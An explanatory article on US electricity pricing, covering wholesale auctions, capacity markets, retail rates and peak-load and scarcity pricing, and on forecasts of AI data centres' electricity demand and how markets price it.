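# AI's electricity demand and whether markets can price it efficiently

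## How is electricity priced, and what would an efficient price be?

Data centres are buildings full of computer servers. Those that train and run general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems can each draw as much power as a city. Their demand is growing quickly, while the power plants and lines that serve them take years to build. This has turned an old problem in economics into a public dispute over whether the price a data centre pays matches the cost of supplying it and, if not, who covers the difference. In much of the United States, power plants receive one price in a wholesale market and customers see another on their bills, and neither is quite what an economist would call efficient.

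### Power, energy and the grid

Power is the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a customer uses it, measured in kilowatts (kW), megawatts (MW, a thousand kilowatts) and gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Energy is power multiplied by time, so one megawatt sustained for one hour is one megawatt-hour (MWh). A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876,000 MWh over the 8,760 hours of a year. The average household worldwide uses about 5 MWh a year, according to the economists Joskow and Léautier in *Optimal Wholesale Pricing and Investment in Generation*, so the data centre uses as much electricity as about 175,000 homes. In the industry, "load" means both demand at a given moment and the customer that causes it.

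The cost of energy comes from fuel, while the cost of power comes from building plants and wires large enough for the year's highest demand, however briefly it lasts. In 2009, French demand peaked at 92,400 MW for a single half-hour on a February evening, and its lowest level was about a third of that. *Competitive Electricity Markets and Investment in New Generating Capacity* (Joskow, 2006) cites figures for New England in 2001, when 55% of the generating capacity produced 93% of the energy and the rest was idle for most of the year.

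The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2026) divides the power system into generation (power plants), transmission (high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances) and distribution (local wires that reach homes and most businesses). Some heavy users, such as large factories, take power straight from the transmission lines.

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, because the wires store nothing and batteries and reservoirs can cover only part of a gap. When customers use more power than the plants supply, the frequency of the alternating current drops, and if it leaves a narrow band, parts of the system disconnect automatically. In August 2019 two British power plants failed at the same time, and automatic switches cut off a million customers. Every grid therefore has an operator with authority to start and stop plants and, as a last resort, to disconnect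 customers. Joskow and Léautier point out that the oil trade has no such operator.

### How a wholesale auction sets a price

For most of the twentieth century, one utility in each US district typically owned all three parts of the system. Federal laws passed in 1978 and 1992 opened generation to competition, and in many regions plant owners now sell their output through an auction. A non-profit grid operator runs both the auction and the transmission system. PJM, the largest, covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, and ERCOT covers most of Texas. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates these wholesale markets, except ERCOT's, which lies within a single state.

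Plant owners offer power for each hour of the next day at a stated price. In a competitive market, that price is close to the plant's running cost, which is mostly fuel. The operator accepts offers from cheapest to most expensive until they meet expected demand. The last offer accepted sets the price that every accepted plant receives. A second market, updated every few minutes, settles differences from the plan, as FERC's *Energy Markets* explains.

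In Joskow and Léautier's illustrative figures, a nuclear plant with a running cost of €10/MWh thus receives the same price per MWh as a gas turbine with a running cost of €130/MWh. The nuclear plant's fixed costs, mainly construction, are €299,000 per MW each year, compared with €53,000 for the turbine. The nuclear plant can cover its fixed costs only with the margin it earns in hours when the price exceeds its running cost.

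Prices rise steeply near the top of the supply stack. In an illustration from NREL, a US government energy laboratory, increasing demand from 25 GW to 35 GW raises the price from $80/MWh to $240/MWh. Prices also depend on fuel costs, particularly for gas, which sets the price in most hours and most regional markets, according to *U.S. wholesale day-ahead electricity prices rose in 2025 with higher natural gas* (2026), a bulletin from the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. In New England, ISO Newswire's *Monthly wholesale electricity prices and demand in New England, February 2026* (2026) put the average real-time price for that month at $127.38/MWh, down from about $155/MWh in January, when gas was even more expensive.

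A region has a single electricity price only while its transmission lines have spare capacity. Operators keep the flow on each line below its limit so that the system could survive the sudden loss of a plant or another line. Suppose a city has its own gas plants, which run at $90/MWh, and a line to a region where the next megawatt-hour costs $30. While the line has spare capacity, both places pay $30. Once it is full, the city's own plants have to meet any further demand there, so the city's price rises to $90 while the other region's stays at $30. Engineers call this congestion. The $60 gap is the implicit price of moving a megawatt-hour over the line, and it falls to zero when the line has spare capacity.

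Grid operators calculate such a price, called the locational marginal price, for each point or zone of the network. It is the sum of the cost of generating the next unit, the cost of congestion, and the cost of energy lost in transmission. If two identical data centres were at opposite ends of that full line, the energy used by one would cost three times as much as the energy used by the other.

In some regions, plants also earn money for being available. FERC's *Understanding Wholesale Capacity Markets* lists four grid operators that run capacity markets, including PJM. In these auctions, plant owners, and customers who promise to cut their demand when asked, commit to being available in a future period and face penalties if they fail. PJM normally holds its auction three years ahead, which leaves time to build new plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PJM's Electric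 Capacity Market* (2025). Utilities buy enough capacity to cover their customers' expected demand plus a reserve, and pass the cost on. Prices are usually quoted in dollars per megawatt-day, so a plant that needs $80,000 per MW each year needs about $219 per MW-day.

Capacity markets pay plants extra mainly because energy prices alone have tended not to cover their fixed costs, a gap economists call missing money. ERCOT has no capacity market and relies instead on very high energy prices when supply is tight. Joskow and Léautier consider a capacity market a legitimate political choice but not an economic necessity.

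### Retail rates and average cost

Few customers see any of these hourly prices. A household buys from a utility at a rate that usually stays the same from hour to hour, and for the wires at least, a regulator decides how much the utility may collect. For investor-owned companies this is a state commission; city-owned utilities and co-operatives mostly answer to local governments or to their members. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from the state regulators' national association, gives the basic formula:

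revenue requirement = (rate of return × rate base) + operation and maintenance + depreciation + taxes

The rate base is the money the utility has invested in plants and wires, and the rate of return compensates its lenders and shareholders. After setting the total, the regulator divides it among customer classes, mainly residential, commercial and industrial. According to EIA's *Factors affecting electricity prices*, US homes paid an average of 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour ($173/MWh) in 2025, and industrial customers paid 8.62 cents. Large users pay less partly because they take power at high voltage and need less of the local network. The American Public Power Association attributes 58% of the cost of electricity to generation, 13% to transmission and 29% to distribution, though the shares vary widely between utilities.

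A rate of this kind recovers average cost, the total cost of the system divided by the units sold. Marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, can be well above or below it. For example, a utility that spends $100 million a year to deliver a million MWh would charge $100/MWh. If a new customer using 100,000 MWh a year adds $15 million to the utility's costs, or $150/MWh, the average rises to about $104.50/MWh. The new customer then pays about $4.5 million less than the cost it causes, and the other customers make up the difference. If serving it adds only $5 million, because plants and lines had spare capacity, the average falls to about $95.50/MWh and the other customers pay less. Much of the argument over data centres and household bills is about which of these cases applies.

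Most of the Southeast and parts of the West have no regional auction. One utility typically still owns both the plants and the wires, trades with neighbouring utilities by private contract, and asks its state regulator to approve a long-term plan for meeting demand. It has the same reason to run its cheapest plants first. Power still has a marginal cost in each hour, but no market publishes it.

### The efficient price

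Economists call a price efficient when each user pays the marginal cost of their use at that time and place. When some plants are idle, the marginal cost is the running cost of the next plant, plus congestion and losses. Many economists would add the damage from that plant's pollution. When every plant is running at its limit, one more unit for one customer means one less for another, so the marginal cost is what the second customer would have paid to keep that unit. A price at that level is called a scarcity price, and it can be many times any plant's fuel cost per unit.

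Joskow and Léautier describe a family that uses five kilowatt-hours on a winter evening. The family values one for heating at 30 cents, one for lighting at 15 cents, one for televisions and computers at 10 cents, and two for the dishwasher and washing machine at 5 cents each. If supply costs 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, all five are worth using. If it costs 12 cents, only heating and lighting are, and a price of 12 cents leads the family to leave the rest for later. A flat rate of 7 cents is wasteful in both cases, because the family puts off the dishes when supply costs only 3 cents and keeps the television on when it costs 12.

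The case for marginal-cost pricing is older than the power industry. Moye and Meyn (2018), in *The Use of Marginal Energy Costs in the Design of U.S. Capacity Markets*, trace it to the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who wrote about bridge tolls in 1844. Harold Hotelling argued in the 1930s that a toll on an uncrowded bridge turns away people whose crossing would have cost nothing. Ronald Coase replied in 1946 that a business whose marginal cost is below its average cost will lose money if it charges only marginal cost. A power plant that earned only its fuel cost in every hour would never recover the cost of building it.

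Marcel Boiteux, a French economist who later became chairman of the state utility Électricité de France, supplied the answer for power plants in 1949. Economists know it as peak-load pricing. In hours when capacity is slack, the price equals running cost. In hours when demand uses all the capacity, the price rises until demand fits. At the right level of capacity, the margins earned in those tight hours add up to the yearly cost of one more megawatt:

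Σ (pₜ − c) = F

Here pₜ is the price in hour t, c is the running cost, F is the yearly fixed cost of one MW of capacity, and the sum runs over the hours when all capacity is in use. An investor who adds a megawatt earns nothing above running cost in other hours, so they must recover F in these. Investors keep building as long as the sum exceeds F, and the added capacity lowers the sum until building more is no longer profitable. The price in these hours is also the most the last customer served would pay, so the same condition sets the value of an extra megawatt equal to its cost.

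Suppose running cost is $40/MWh, capacity costs $80,000 per MW each year, and capacity is scarce in 100 hours. To recover the capacity cost, the price in each of those hours must be $800 above running cost, so it is $840 in the scarce hours and $40 in the other 8,660. The table shows what three customers, each with a demand of 1 MW, would pay for a year under these prices and under a flat rate of $49.13, the average of the hourly prices.

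| Customer | Energy used | Bill at efficient prices | Average price | Bill at flat $49.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs constantly | 8,760 MWh | $430,400 | $49.13 | $430,400 |
| Stops for the 100 scarce hours | 8,660 MWh | $346,400 | $40.00 | $425,500 |
| Runs only in the 100 scarce hours | 100 MWh | $84,000 | $840.00 | $4,900 |

At efficient prices, the customer with constant demand saves $84,000 by stopping for 100 hours. The system saves the same amount if it can do without that megawatt of capacity and the fuel to run it. On the flat rate, the customer would save only $4,900. A data centre might well leave its costly chips idle for 100 hours to save $84,000, but would be unlikely to do so for $4,900.

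The flat rate also moves money between customers. At $49.13, the utility loses heavily on customers like the one in the last row. If it served one such customer and one constant one, it would need a flat rate of about $58 to break even. The constant customer would then pay about $78,000 a year more than its supply cost, so a steady load can subsidise other customers.

The same rule applies to real systems, which have several kinds of plant. Joskow gives a numerical example with three technologies that cost $20, $35 and $80/MWh to run. If prices never rise above running cost, every plant falls $80,000 per MW short each year, which is the yearly capital cost of the cheapest plant to build. A price of $4,000/MWh for about 20 hours a year covers the shortfall for all three.

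How high the price must go, and for how long, depends on how readily customers cut back. Joskow and Léautier report estimates that assume a running cost of €50 and a capacity cost of €60,000. If every customer sees the hourly price and responds strongly, there are about 600 tight hours, with prices up to €350. If only a fifth of demand responds, and weakly, there are about 50 tight hours, with prices up to €3,300. If no one responded, the operator would have to disconnect people and set the price from an official guess at what an outage costs them.

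The peak can also move if enough customers shift their use from the 100 scarce hours to neighbouring ones, which then become scarce too. The textbook chapter *Peak-load Pricing* shows that with two periods, either one remains the peak and its customers pay the whole capacity cost, or prices level demand across both and customers in both periods share the cost. The $840 figure is therefore accurate for the first megawatt of demand that stops, but less accurate for the thousandth.

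Moye and Meyn doubt that hourly prices can guide investments that last for decades, and want more long-term planning. They object to relying on the market to reach the right amount of capacity, which doesn't rule out using marginal cost to measure what a megawatt is worth in a given hour. Électricité de France, a state monopoly, combined planning with marginal-cost tariffs, which it adopted in the 1950s.

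Actual US rates depart from the standard in both level and timing. In *Do Two Electricity Pricing Wrongs Make a Right?*, Borenstein and Bushnell (2022) compared residential rates with marginal cost, including the cost of pollution, and found that rates exceed average marginal cost in most of the country. In a standard model of demand, the waste from a constant price grows with the squared gap between that price and marginal cost in each hour. Some of this waste comes from setting the wrong average price, and the rest comes from not varying the price by hour. Borenstein and Bushnell found that the lack of variation caused more waste for most utilities, assuming customers would respond to hourly changes as much as to a change in the average. In California and a few other places, the wrong average caused more. In the worked example above, the flat rate equals the average of the hourly prices,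 so all of the waste comes from the lack of variation.

A capacity market alone does not solve this problem. Hogan (2015) warns in *Electricity Market Design* that spreading capacity costs across all customers weakens the incentive to cut demand in the hours that make the capacity necessary.

### Efficiency and distribution

Disputes about data centres often conflate efficiency (whether people use the right amount of electricity at the right time and place) with distribution (who pays for the system).

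In the NREL illustration, a rise in demand from 25 to 35 GW raises the price from $80 to $240/MWh. Buyers of the first 25 GW, if they pay the market price, then pay an extra $4 million an hour for the same electricity. That money goes to the owners of plants that were already running and pays for no additional fuel. The new demand is efficient if its users value the power at more than it costs to produce. Existing customers are worse off whether or not it is efficient, and may reasonably object.

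Network costs also raise the question of who should pay. As with Hotelling's bridge, the marginal cost of using a power line with spare capacity is near zero, so efficient prices will not cover most of the network's cost. Regulators can add the remainder to the price of each unit, which discourages worthwhile use, or collect it through fixed charges, which don't change the price of the next unit but fall more heavily on small customers. *Paying for Power in the Age of AI*, from an economist's newsletter called Knowledge Problem, describes how the commission in a state rate hearing decides who bears the cost and risk of preparing for demand that may never arrive.

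A fair split of the bill can still be inefficient. Suppose a regulator charged the constant customer in the table its full $430,400 as a fixed yearly sum. Other customers would pay none of its costs, but the constant customer would have no reason to switch anything off in the 100 scarce hours, when doing so would be worth $84,000 to the system.

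## How much electricity does AI use, and what is unusual about its demand?

Utilities bill a data centre as one customer, whether its servers train an AI model or store photographs. Published totals therefore cover data centres as a whole, and the AI share must be estimated separately. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) found no public utility forecast in the United States that counts AI as a separate category.

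The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh each) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. It projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, which would double their share of world electricity demand from 1.5% to about 3%.

Data centers' share of electricity use is already higher in the US, at about 4.5% in 2024, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, expects that share to reach 9% to 17% by 2030, with use growing from 177–192 TWh to 380–790 TWh (*Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs*, 2026). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith,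 Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates 192 TWh for 2024 and 649 TWh for 2030 (range 521 to 843 TWh), which would be 11.8% of US electricity.

AI uses a minority of data-centre electricity today but accounts for most of the expected growth. EPRI attributes 15% to 25% of current data-centre electricity to AI, which for 2024 would be 27 to 48 TWh, or an average of 3 to 5.5 GW. That is consistent with a separate estimate by EPRI and the research group Epoch AI of 5 GW in 2025 and more than 50 GW by 2030, reported in RTO Insider's *EPRI, Epoch AI Estimate Power Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of all data-centre electricity in 2030, excluding the power needed to cool them. The IEA reports that consumption at AI-focused sites rose 50% in 2025 and projects that it will triple by 2030. These figures aren't interchangeable because EPRI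 counts AI workloads, Smith and colleagues count servers, and the IEA counts whole sites.

Forecasters of AI's electricity demand start from hardware, buildings or requests for power, because multiplying the number of queries by the energy each one uses would give a poor forecast. The IEA reports that the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video or running an AI agent through a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer, and nobody knows how fast people will adopt these uses.

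### Counting chips, sites and requests

Smith and colleagues start with chips. They take market researchers' figures for shipments of servers and AI chips, assume that an AI server runs for five years, and so arrive at the number in service each year. They multiply that number by each server's average power and by 8,760 hours, add storage and networking equipment, and scale up the result for cooling and electrical losses. Average power depends on how hard the server works:

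average power = (utilisation × working power) + ((1 − utilisation) × idle power)

Utilisation here means how much computing a server does over the year, as a share of its maximum. The reference case for 2030 assumes 80% utilisation for servers that train models and 20% for servers that run finished models to answer users' requests, which is called inference. An idle AI server still draws 20% of its rated power, the maximum listed on the manufacturer's specification sheet. If we assume for simplicity that a server draws its full rated power while working, a training server averages 84% of its rated power and an inference server 36%.

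Inference utilisation is low because operators install enough servers for the busiest hours. The 20% figure comes from conversations with industry experts, and Smith and colleagues say almost no measured data exist to check it. They tested a case with both idle power and inference utilisation at 30%. In the simplified formula, this raises an inference server's average power from 36% to 51% of its rating. In the full model, with the same number of chips, it raises the 2030 total from 649 to 782 TWh.

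The chip counts are also uncertain. Between successive releases of the market data, some forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 fell by as much as half, while forecasts of revenue rose, because manufacturers are selling fewer, more powerful chips. Cutting AI chip shipments by 15% lowers Smith and colleagues' 2030 estimate from 649 TWh to 578 TWh. In 2025 the IEA used a broadly similar method and projected roughly 430 TWh for the United States, a gap that Smith and colleagues attribute to different shipment assumptions. The IEA has barely changed its world total since then. If both the 649 TWh and the IEA's world total of 950 TWh were right, the US share of the world's data-centre consumption would rise from a little under half to more than two-thirds in six years, so one of the two forecasts is probably well off.

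For *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues), EPRI counted projects under construction, in advanced planning and in early planning, then assumed how many of each would be running by 2030. The low scenario includes most of the projects under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. The high scenario includes all of both groups and 30% of those in early planning. The current range is about 60% higher than EPRI's 2024 projections, mainly because developers have announced and started so many projects since then. It also includes cryptocurrency mining, which the Berkeley figures leave out.

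Permits and site visits show how large a building is, but not how much power it uses. Watten and colleagues could not observe consumption, so they assumed that data centres use 50% of their capacity. Any figure in gigawatts has the same problem, because developers request connections large enough to run every server at full load, plus cooling and a margin for backup and maintenance. Smith and colleagues put average use at around 50% of the requested connection, but note that the evidence is thin. Their 649 TWh is an average draw of 74 GW but corresponds to 148 GW of connections, so treating the connection figure as consumption would double the true amount.

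The third method adds up what utilities expect, based largely on what customers have asked for. Grid Strategies found that utilities' forecasts of peak demand growth totalled 166 GW in 2025, up from 64 GW a year earlier. Data centres accounted for roughly 90 GW of this. In the Berkeley reference case, average demand grows by 52 GW between 2024 and 2030. Some of the difference is justified because utilities have to plan for peak rather than average demand, but customers' requests are also inflated.

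### Training and inference as loads

A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 MW, and a large AI site can exceed 100 MW, according to the IEA. EPRI gives a range of 100 to 1,000 MW for a single new data centre. AI hardware also draws a lot of power in a small space. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the engineering literature, reports that one cabinet of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin system consumes 190 to 230 kW.

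Data centres are geographically concentrated. They use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI's scenarios put their share in 2030 at between about 40% and nearly 60%. In EPRI's medium scenario, the share exceeds 20% in eight states by then. New sites are also appearing in Ohio, Indiana, Pennsylvania and Louisiana, where developers of large training centres have found land and available power. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a data centre can be running two to three years after work begins. Most utilities take longer than that to plan and build the plants and lines to supply it.

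Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months. Its demand is steady from hour to hour, like a large factory's, but can be very uneven from second to second because the chips all compute, stop to exchange results, and start again together. The whole group also pauses every so often to save its progress. Mughees and colleagues describe power falling from near the maximum towards an idle level of 20% to 25% within seconds, then recovering as quickly. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 Nvidia chips. At about 0.7 kW each, the chips alone draw 11 MW. On a 500 MW campus working on a single training run, a fall to 25% would cut demand on the grid by 375 MW unless batteries on site absorbed the change.

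Electricity demand from inference rises and falls over the day and the week as people use AI, and a company can't postpone an answer that someone is waiting for. The electricity needed for an individual request is also hard to predict, since nobody knows how long the answer will be until the model finishes it.

Both kinds of site depend on electronic equipment that reacts to disturbances on the grid. Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, traced a persistent oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second in its local network to a single data-centre campus. Data centres can also disconnect suddenly. After a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia in July 2026, more than 3 GW of data-centre load left the grid, the largest such event on record. Voltage rose across the region until operators restored normal conditions.

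### What happens when one site does both

Many data centres run both kinds of work on the same chips. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026) simulated such a site in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*. They used records of 98,000 batch jobs (work that can wait in a queue, such as training) from a computing centre at MIT, including each job's power use, and of 44 million requests to language models on Microsoft's Azure service. The Azure records contained no power data, so the researchers added separate measurements of the energy that models use to generate text. In the simulation, inference gets chips first, and batch jobs use the rest. They held the number of chips and the overall workload constant and varied only inference's share of that workload.

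Variability measures how far a site's power strays from its average over the whole run, and ramping measures how much it changes from one 15-minute interval to the next. As the inference share rises from zero, variability first falls and then rises, so power at a mixed site often stays closer to its average than at a site that does only training or only inference. At busy sites, ramping instead rises and then falls, peaking at an intermediate mix.

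The queue explains the first result, because waiting batch jobs start on idle chips when users send fewer requests. In simulations with batch jobs alone, changes in the number of jobs arriving over four hours had little to do with the number running, because the queue absorbed the bursts. Inference has almost no queue, so a burst of requests raises power use within minutes, and batch jobs offset only part of the increase. They offset less if they rarely save their progress, because they then can't pause and resume at short notice. When inference makes up a very high share of the work, the chips are already full, so a further burst can't raise power use much.

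A site's demand can look flat on a daily chart but still change too quickly within 15 minutes for power plants to follow easily. It is less clear how far this applies to the largest AI campuses. The batch jobs came from an academic centre, and a campus devoted to one months-long training run may have no queue of small jobs to fill the gaps. The simulation also leaves out cooling and batteries, which may smooth the load before it reaches the grid, and a 15-minute measure misses drops that last only seconds.

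### Comparison with heavy industry

An aluminium smelter can also draw hundreds of megawatts day and night, so large, steady demand is not new, and hourly prices work well enough for it. In the earlier worked example, the customer with constant demand paid the same under efficient prices as under the flat rate.

The fastest swings are more unusual, although arc furnaces in steelworks also cause abrupt ones. These swings have little effect on energy prices because US wholesale markets update prices only every few minutes. A site whose demand drops by half and recovers within ten seconds pays about as much as a steady site with the same average demand. Its neighbours may still suffer from unstable voltage, which grid operators have to control through technical rules and equipment. Changes over 15 minutes do affect prices, because other plants have to raise or lower their output to match.

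Unlike smelting, computing can also move. A company with several data centres can run a job in another city, or later the same night if the work can wait. Pan, Alexakis and Konstantinou (2026), in *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap*, modelled 11 Texas sites belonging to six operators, using the capacity planned for 2030. When the operators shifted jobs to the cheapest hours and places, their electricity costs fell by 7% to 21% at summer prices, but the sites' combined peak rose from 7.2 to 9.2 GW. The largest hourly change in demand at any one site rose from about 0.2 to 1.6 GW. The model set no limit on how fast a site could change its demand and kept prices fixed while the load moved, so it probably exaggerates the effect. Still, a price that was correct before the load moved may be wrong afterwards. AI companies may also not accept delays to save on electricity.

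Data-centre clustering affects congestion on power lines and the cost of new ones. It also makes a region more dependent on a single industry. The IEA points out that data-centre growth now depends on outside investors, and therefore on how much they expect AI to earn. If those expectations fell, many projects in the same area could shrink at once, after utilities had already built for them.

### Why requests overstate demand

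By mid-2026, large customers had asked to connect more than 438,000 MW of demand to the Texas grid, and data centres accounted for nearly 90% of it, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). The grid's record demand is 91,308 MW, set on July 22, 2026.

Nobody expects all of this to be built. A developer who wants one data centre may request power in several places and build wherever it can connect soonest, so one project can appear in several forecasts. Other projects never get built. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* describes how a project can have land and a connection request but no financing, finished engineering or customer. Even at a completed site, demand rises gradually as the owner installs servers, and owners often request a larger connection than they need. Grid operators buy capacity to meet forecast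 demand, so a project that is never built can still raise prices for everyone.

A utility can quickly find out which requests for power are serious by asking for money. AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, had 50 customers asking for 30 GW, roughly three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. In 2025 it began to require a non-refundable fee for an engineering study, followed by a contract with minimum payments and exit fees. Developers requested studies for 13.0 GW at 36 sites. By February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5.6 GW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

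The intermediate figure was also too high. In September 2025 the utility's parent company, AEP (2025), gave PJM a forecast of 11.1 GW, which counted only projects whose developers had paid for a study and reduced their total by 15%. That was still about twice what customers signed for five months later. AEP Ohio said in a press release, quoted in The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), that the requirements had filtered out speculative projects. They may also have driven away some real ones, which could have gone to states with easier terms, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many of the lost projects were real.

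Texas has tried to vet its forecast for the whole grid. In April 2026, ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, filed a preliminary forecast that peak demand would reach 367,790 MW by 2032, more than four times the record peak at the time (ERCOT, 2026). The forecast rested on figures from the companies that own the power lines, and data centres made up more than 235,000 MW of it, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?*. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said the forecast was probably too high.

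ERCOT (2026) proposed two ways to correct it. One was to check what share of the data centres due to start by March 2026 had done so, and apply that share to the rest. The other was to count only the projects that met new financial and technical requirements and so qualified for "Batch Zero", the first group of large customers whose connections ERCOT would study together. In June the state regulator chose the second. Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*, reported that at the end of July Vegas told a state senate committee to expect about 175,000 MW by 2032, less than half the April figure.

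The vetting is unfinished. On the day Vegas gave that number, ERCOT's *Assessing The Grid* (2026) listed about 205,000 MW of large loads as eligible for Batch Zero, which is more than his forecast for the whole of Texas. Both figures can be right only if many eligible projects turn out late, small or never built. The screening has been severe in places. At Oncor, a Texas utility, about 44 GW of its nearly 300 GW pipeline qualified, according to Utility Dive. Governor Greg Abbott then paused new data-centre connections until ERCOT had audited the requests. The audit has delayed the final list of projects and the formal forecast, and ERCOT aims to report its results on December 10, 2026.

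## Why do electricity prices miss part of the cost?

US electricity prices depart from marginal cost for three reasons, so even an exact forecast of AI's demand would not settle what a data centre should pay for power. First, caps and operating rules hold the price down in the hours before supply runs out, and when it does run out, the market may produce no price at all. Second, retail rates add the fixed cost of plants and wires to the price of each unit sold. Third, most power plants pay nothing for the damage their pollution does. Some of these errors make electricity too cheap and others make it too expensive, so correcting only one can move the price further from marginal cost.

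### Blackouts have no market price

In most markets, a shortage raises the price until enough buyers choose to drop out. *Capacity Market Fundamentals* (Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, 2013) explains why electricity doesn't work this way. Most customers don't know the hourly price or can't react to it quickly, so demand barely falls however high the price climbs. When every plant is running at its limit and customers still want more, no price can bring demand down to supply. The operator can't pick out the homes that need power least, so it has to disconnect whole districts in turn, which is called a rolling blackout. The plants still running then earn a price that officials have set in the market's rules.

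That official price affects investment long before any blackout. Investors build a rarely used plant for the money it will earn when supply is scarcest, so the price in those hours determines how much capacity they build and therefore how often blackouts occur. Even if competition leads companies to produce power as cheaply as possible, it can't determine how reliable the supply should be.

Some blackouts are worth tolerating, because preventing all of them would cost more than they do. To find the right amount, Cramton and colleagues use the value of lost load, meaning what customers would pay to avoid losing one unit of electricity in a blackout. They assume a value of $20,000/MWh and a cost of $80,000 a year for one megawatt of reliable capacity. If the system is short for five hours a year, another megawatt supplies five megawatt-hours that customers would otherwise lose. Those are worth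 $100,000, so the megawatt is worth building. As capacity grows, the hours of shortage shrink and each new megawatt saves less. At four hours the saving is exactly $80,000, and building should stop:

D = C / V = $80,000 / $20,000 = 4 hours a year

D is the best number of blackout hours per year, C is the yearly cost of a megawatt of capacity, and V is the value of lost load. The formula is Boiteux's peak-load rule with the value of lost load as the scarcity price. It leaves out fuel, which costs little for a plant that runs four hours a year. The system as a whole is short of power for those four hours, but a typical household would lose power for only part of that time.

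The answer depends heavily on V, the value of lost load, which nobody can observe. Joskow's *Capacity Payments in Imperfect Electricity Markets* (2007) uses $4,000/MWh, which would make 20 hours of shortage a year acceptable. Regulators often aim instead for "one day in ten years". Some take this to mean 24 hours of blackouts per decade, which implies a V of about $33,000/MWh if capacity costs $80,000 per MW-year. Others take it to mean a single event of perhaps three hours per decade, which implies about $267,000/MWh. Cramton and colleagues regard the target as arbitrary, but they estimate that the choice between the two readings changes the cost of electricity by perhaps less than 1%, because spare peaking plants are cheap.

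Cramton and colleagues argue that letting the price rise without officials intervening would not fix the problem. In their example, the last plant needed on a hot afternoon costs $200/MWh to run, and customers value lost power at $10,000/MWh on average. A few large buyers watch the price, and the most any of them would pay is $20,000. As air conditioners come on, the price jumps from $200 to just over $1,000, then climbs to $20,000 as those buyers cut back. Other customers then pay twice what the power is worth to them on average, and investors respond by building too many plants. If demand were slightly higher, there would be no market price at all. Buyers and sellers have no way to tell from the market that the price should have stopped at $10,000.

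Even if everyone paid real-time prices, part of the problem would remain, because supply can drop too quickly for customers to respond. In April 2006, four generators in Texas failed and took 1,100 MW off the grid, and the operator resorted to rolling blackouts. Its representative, quoted by Joskow, described the failures as "bang-bang-bang-bang" when explaining why it had not relied on customers to cut their demand.

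### Missing money

Regulators usually cap the price in a shortage far below the value of lost load. They do this because the owner of a plant the system can't do without could otherwise demand almost any price. But the cap removes revenue that plants need to cover their fixed costs.

Hogan (2005), in *On an "Energy Only" Electricity Market Design for Resource Adequacy*, credits the term "missing money" to Roy Shanker and illustrates the problem with a simple gas turbine, which needed about $65,000 per MW each year on top of its running cost. It could earn that in 65 hours with prices $1,000/MWh above its running cost. By some estimates at the time, half or more of this money was missing. Other kinds of plant lose the same amount per megawatt.

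An explicit limit on the market price is one reason prices stay too low when capacity is tight. More often, regulators cap what each plant may offer, and the highest accepted offer sets the price, even when some customer would have paid many times more. Before the price can rise, operators also run down their reserves, lower the voltage, or call up expensive plants under separate deals that don't count towards the market price. Joskow estimates that capacity is this tight for about 10 to 50 hours a year on a typical system. He expects mispricing these hours to cost little in the short run. The larger cost comes later, because investors who expect low prices in those hours build too little capacity.

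In Cramton and colleagues' example, if prices were capped at $1,000/MWh, a new plant would need 80 hours of shortage a year to recover its $80,000 cost, when the efficient number is four. Investors would therefore stop building while shortages still far exceeded four hours a year.

### Scarcity prices or capacity payments

Regulators can restore the money by letting the price rise to the value of lost load whenever supply runs out. Investors then add plants until shortages fall to four hours. Alternatively, regulators can keep the cap, work out how many megawatts would limit shortages to four hours, and buy that amount in a capacity auction. With a $1,000 cap, a plant earns $4,000 in those four hours and needs a capacity payment of $76,000 to reach the same $80,000.

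On this account, both methods depend equally on regulators, who have to estimate either the value of lost load or the right number of megawatts. Cramton and colleagues see practical advantages in the auction, which replaces a few hours of extreme prices with steadier income, gives plant owners less to gain from withholding supply in a crisis, and keeps investors from all building or all holding back at the same time.

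Hogan prefers scarcity pricing, mainly because a capacity payment replaces plant owners' missing revenue but not the incentives that high prices create. If the energy price stays low during a shortage, customers have little reason to save power, and a plant owner may earn more by exporting it to a neighbouring region. He also objects that a capacity requirement puts regulators back in charge of investment, because they have to specify what counts as capacity and how much to buy, and customers pay for their mistakes. Hogan does not expect customers to be exposed to every price spike, since they or their suppliers can sign contracts that fix the price in advance.

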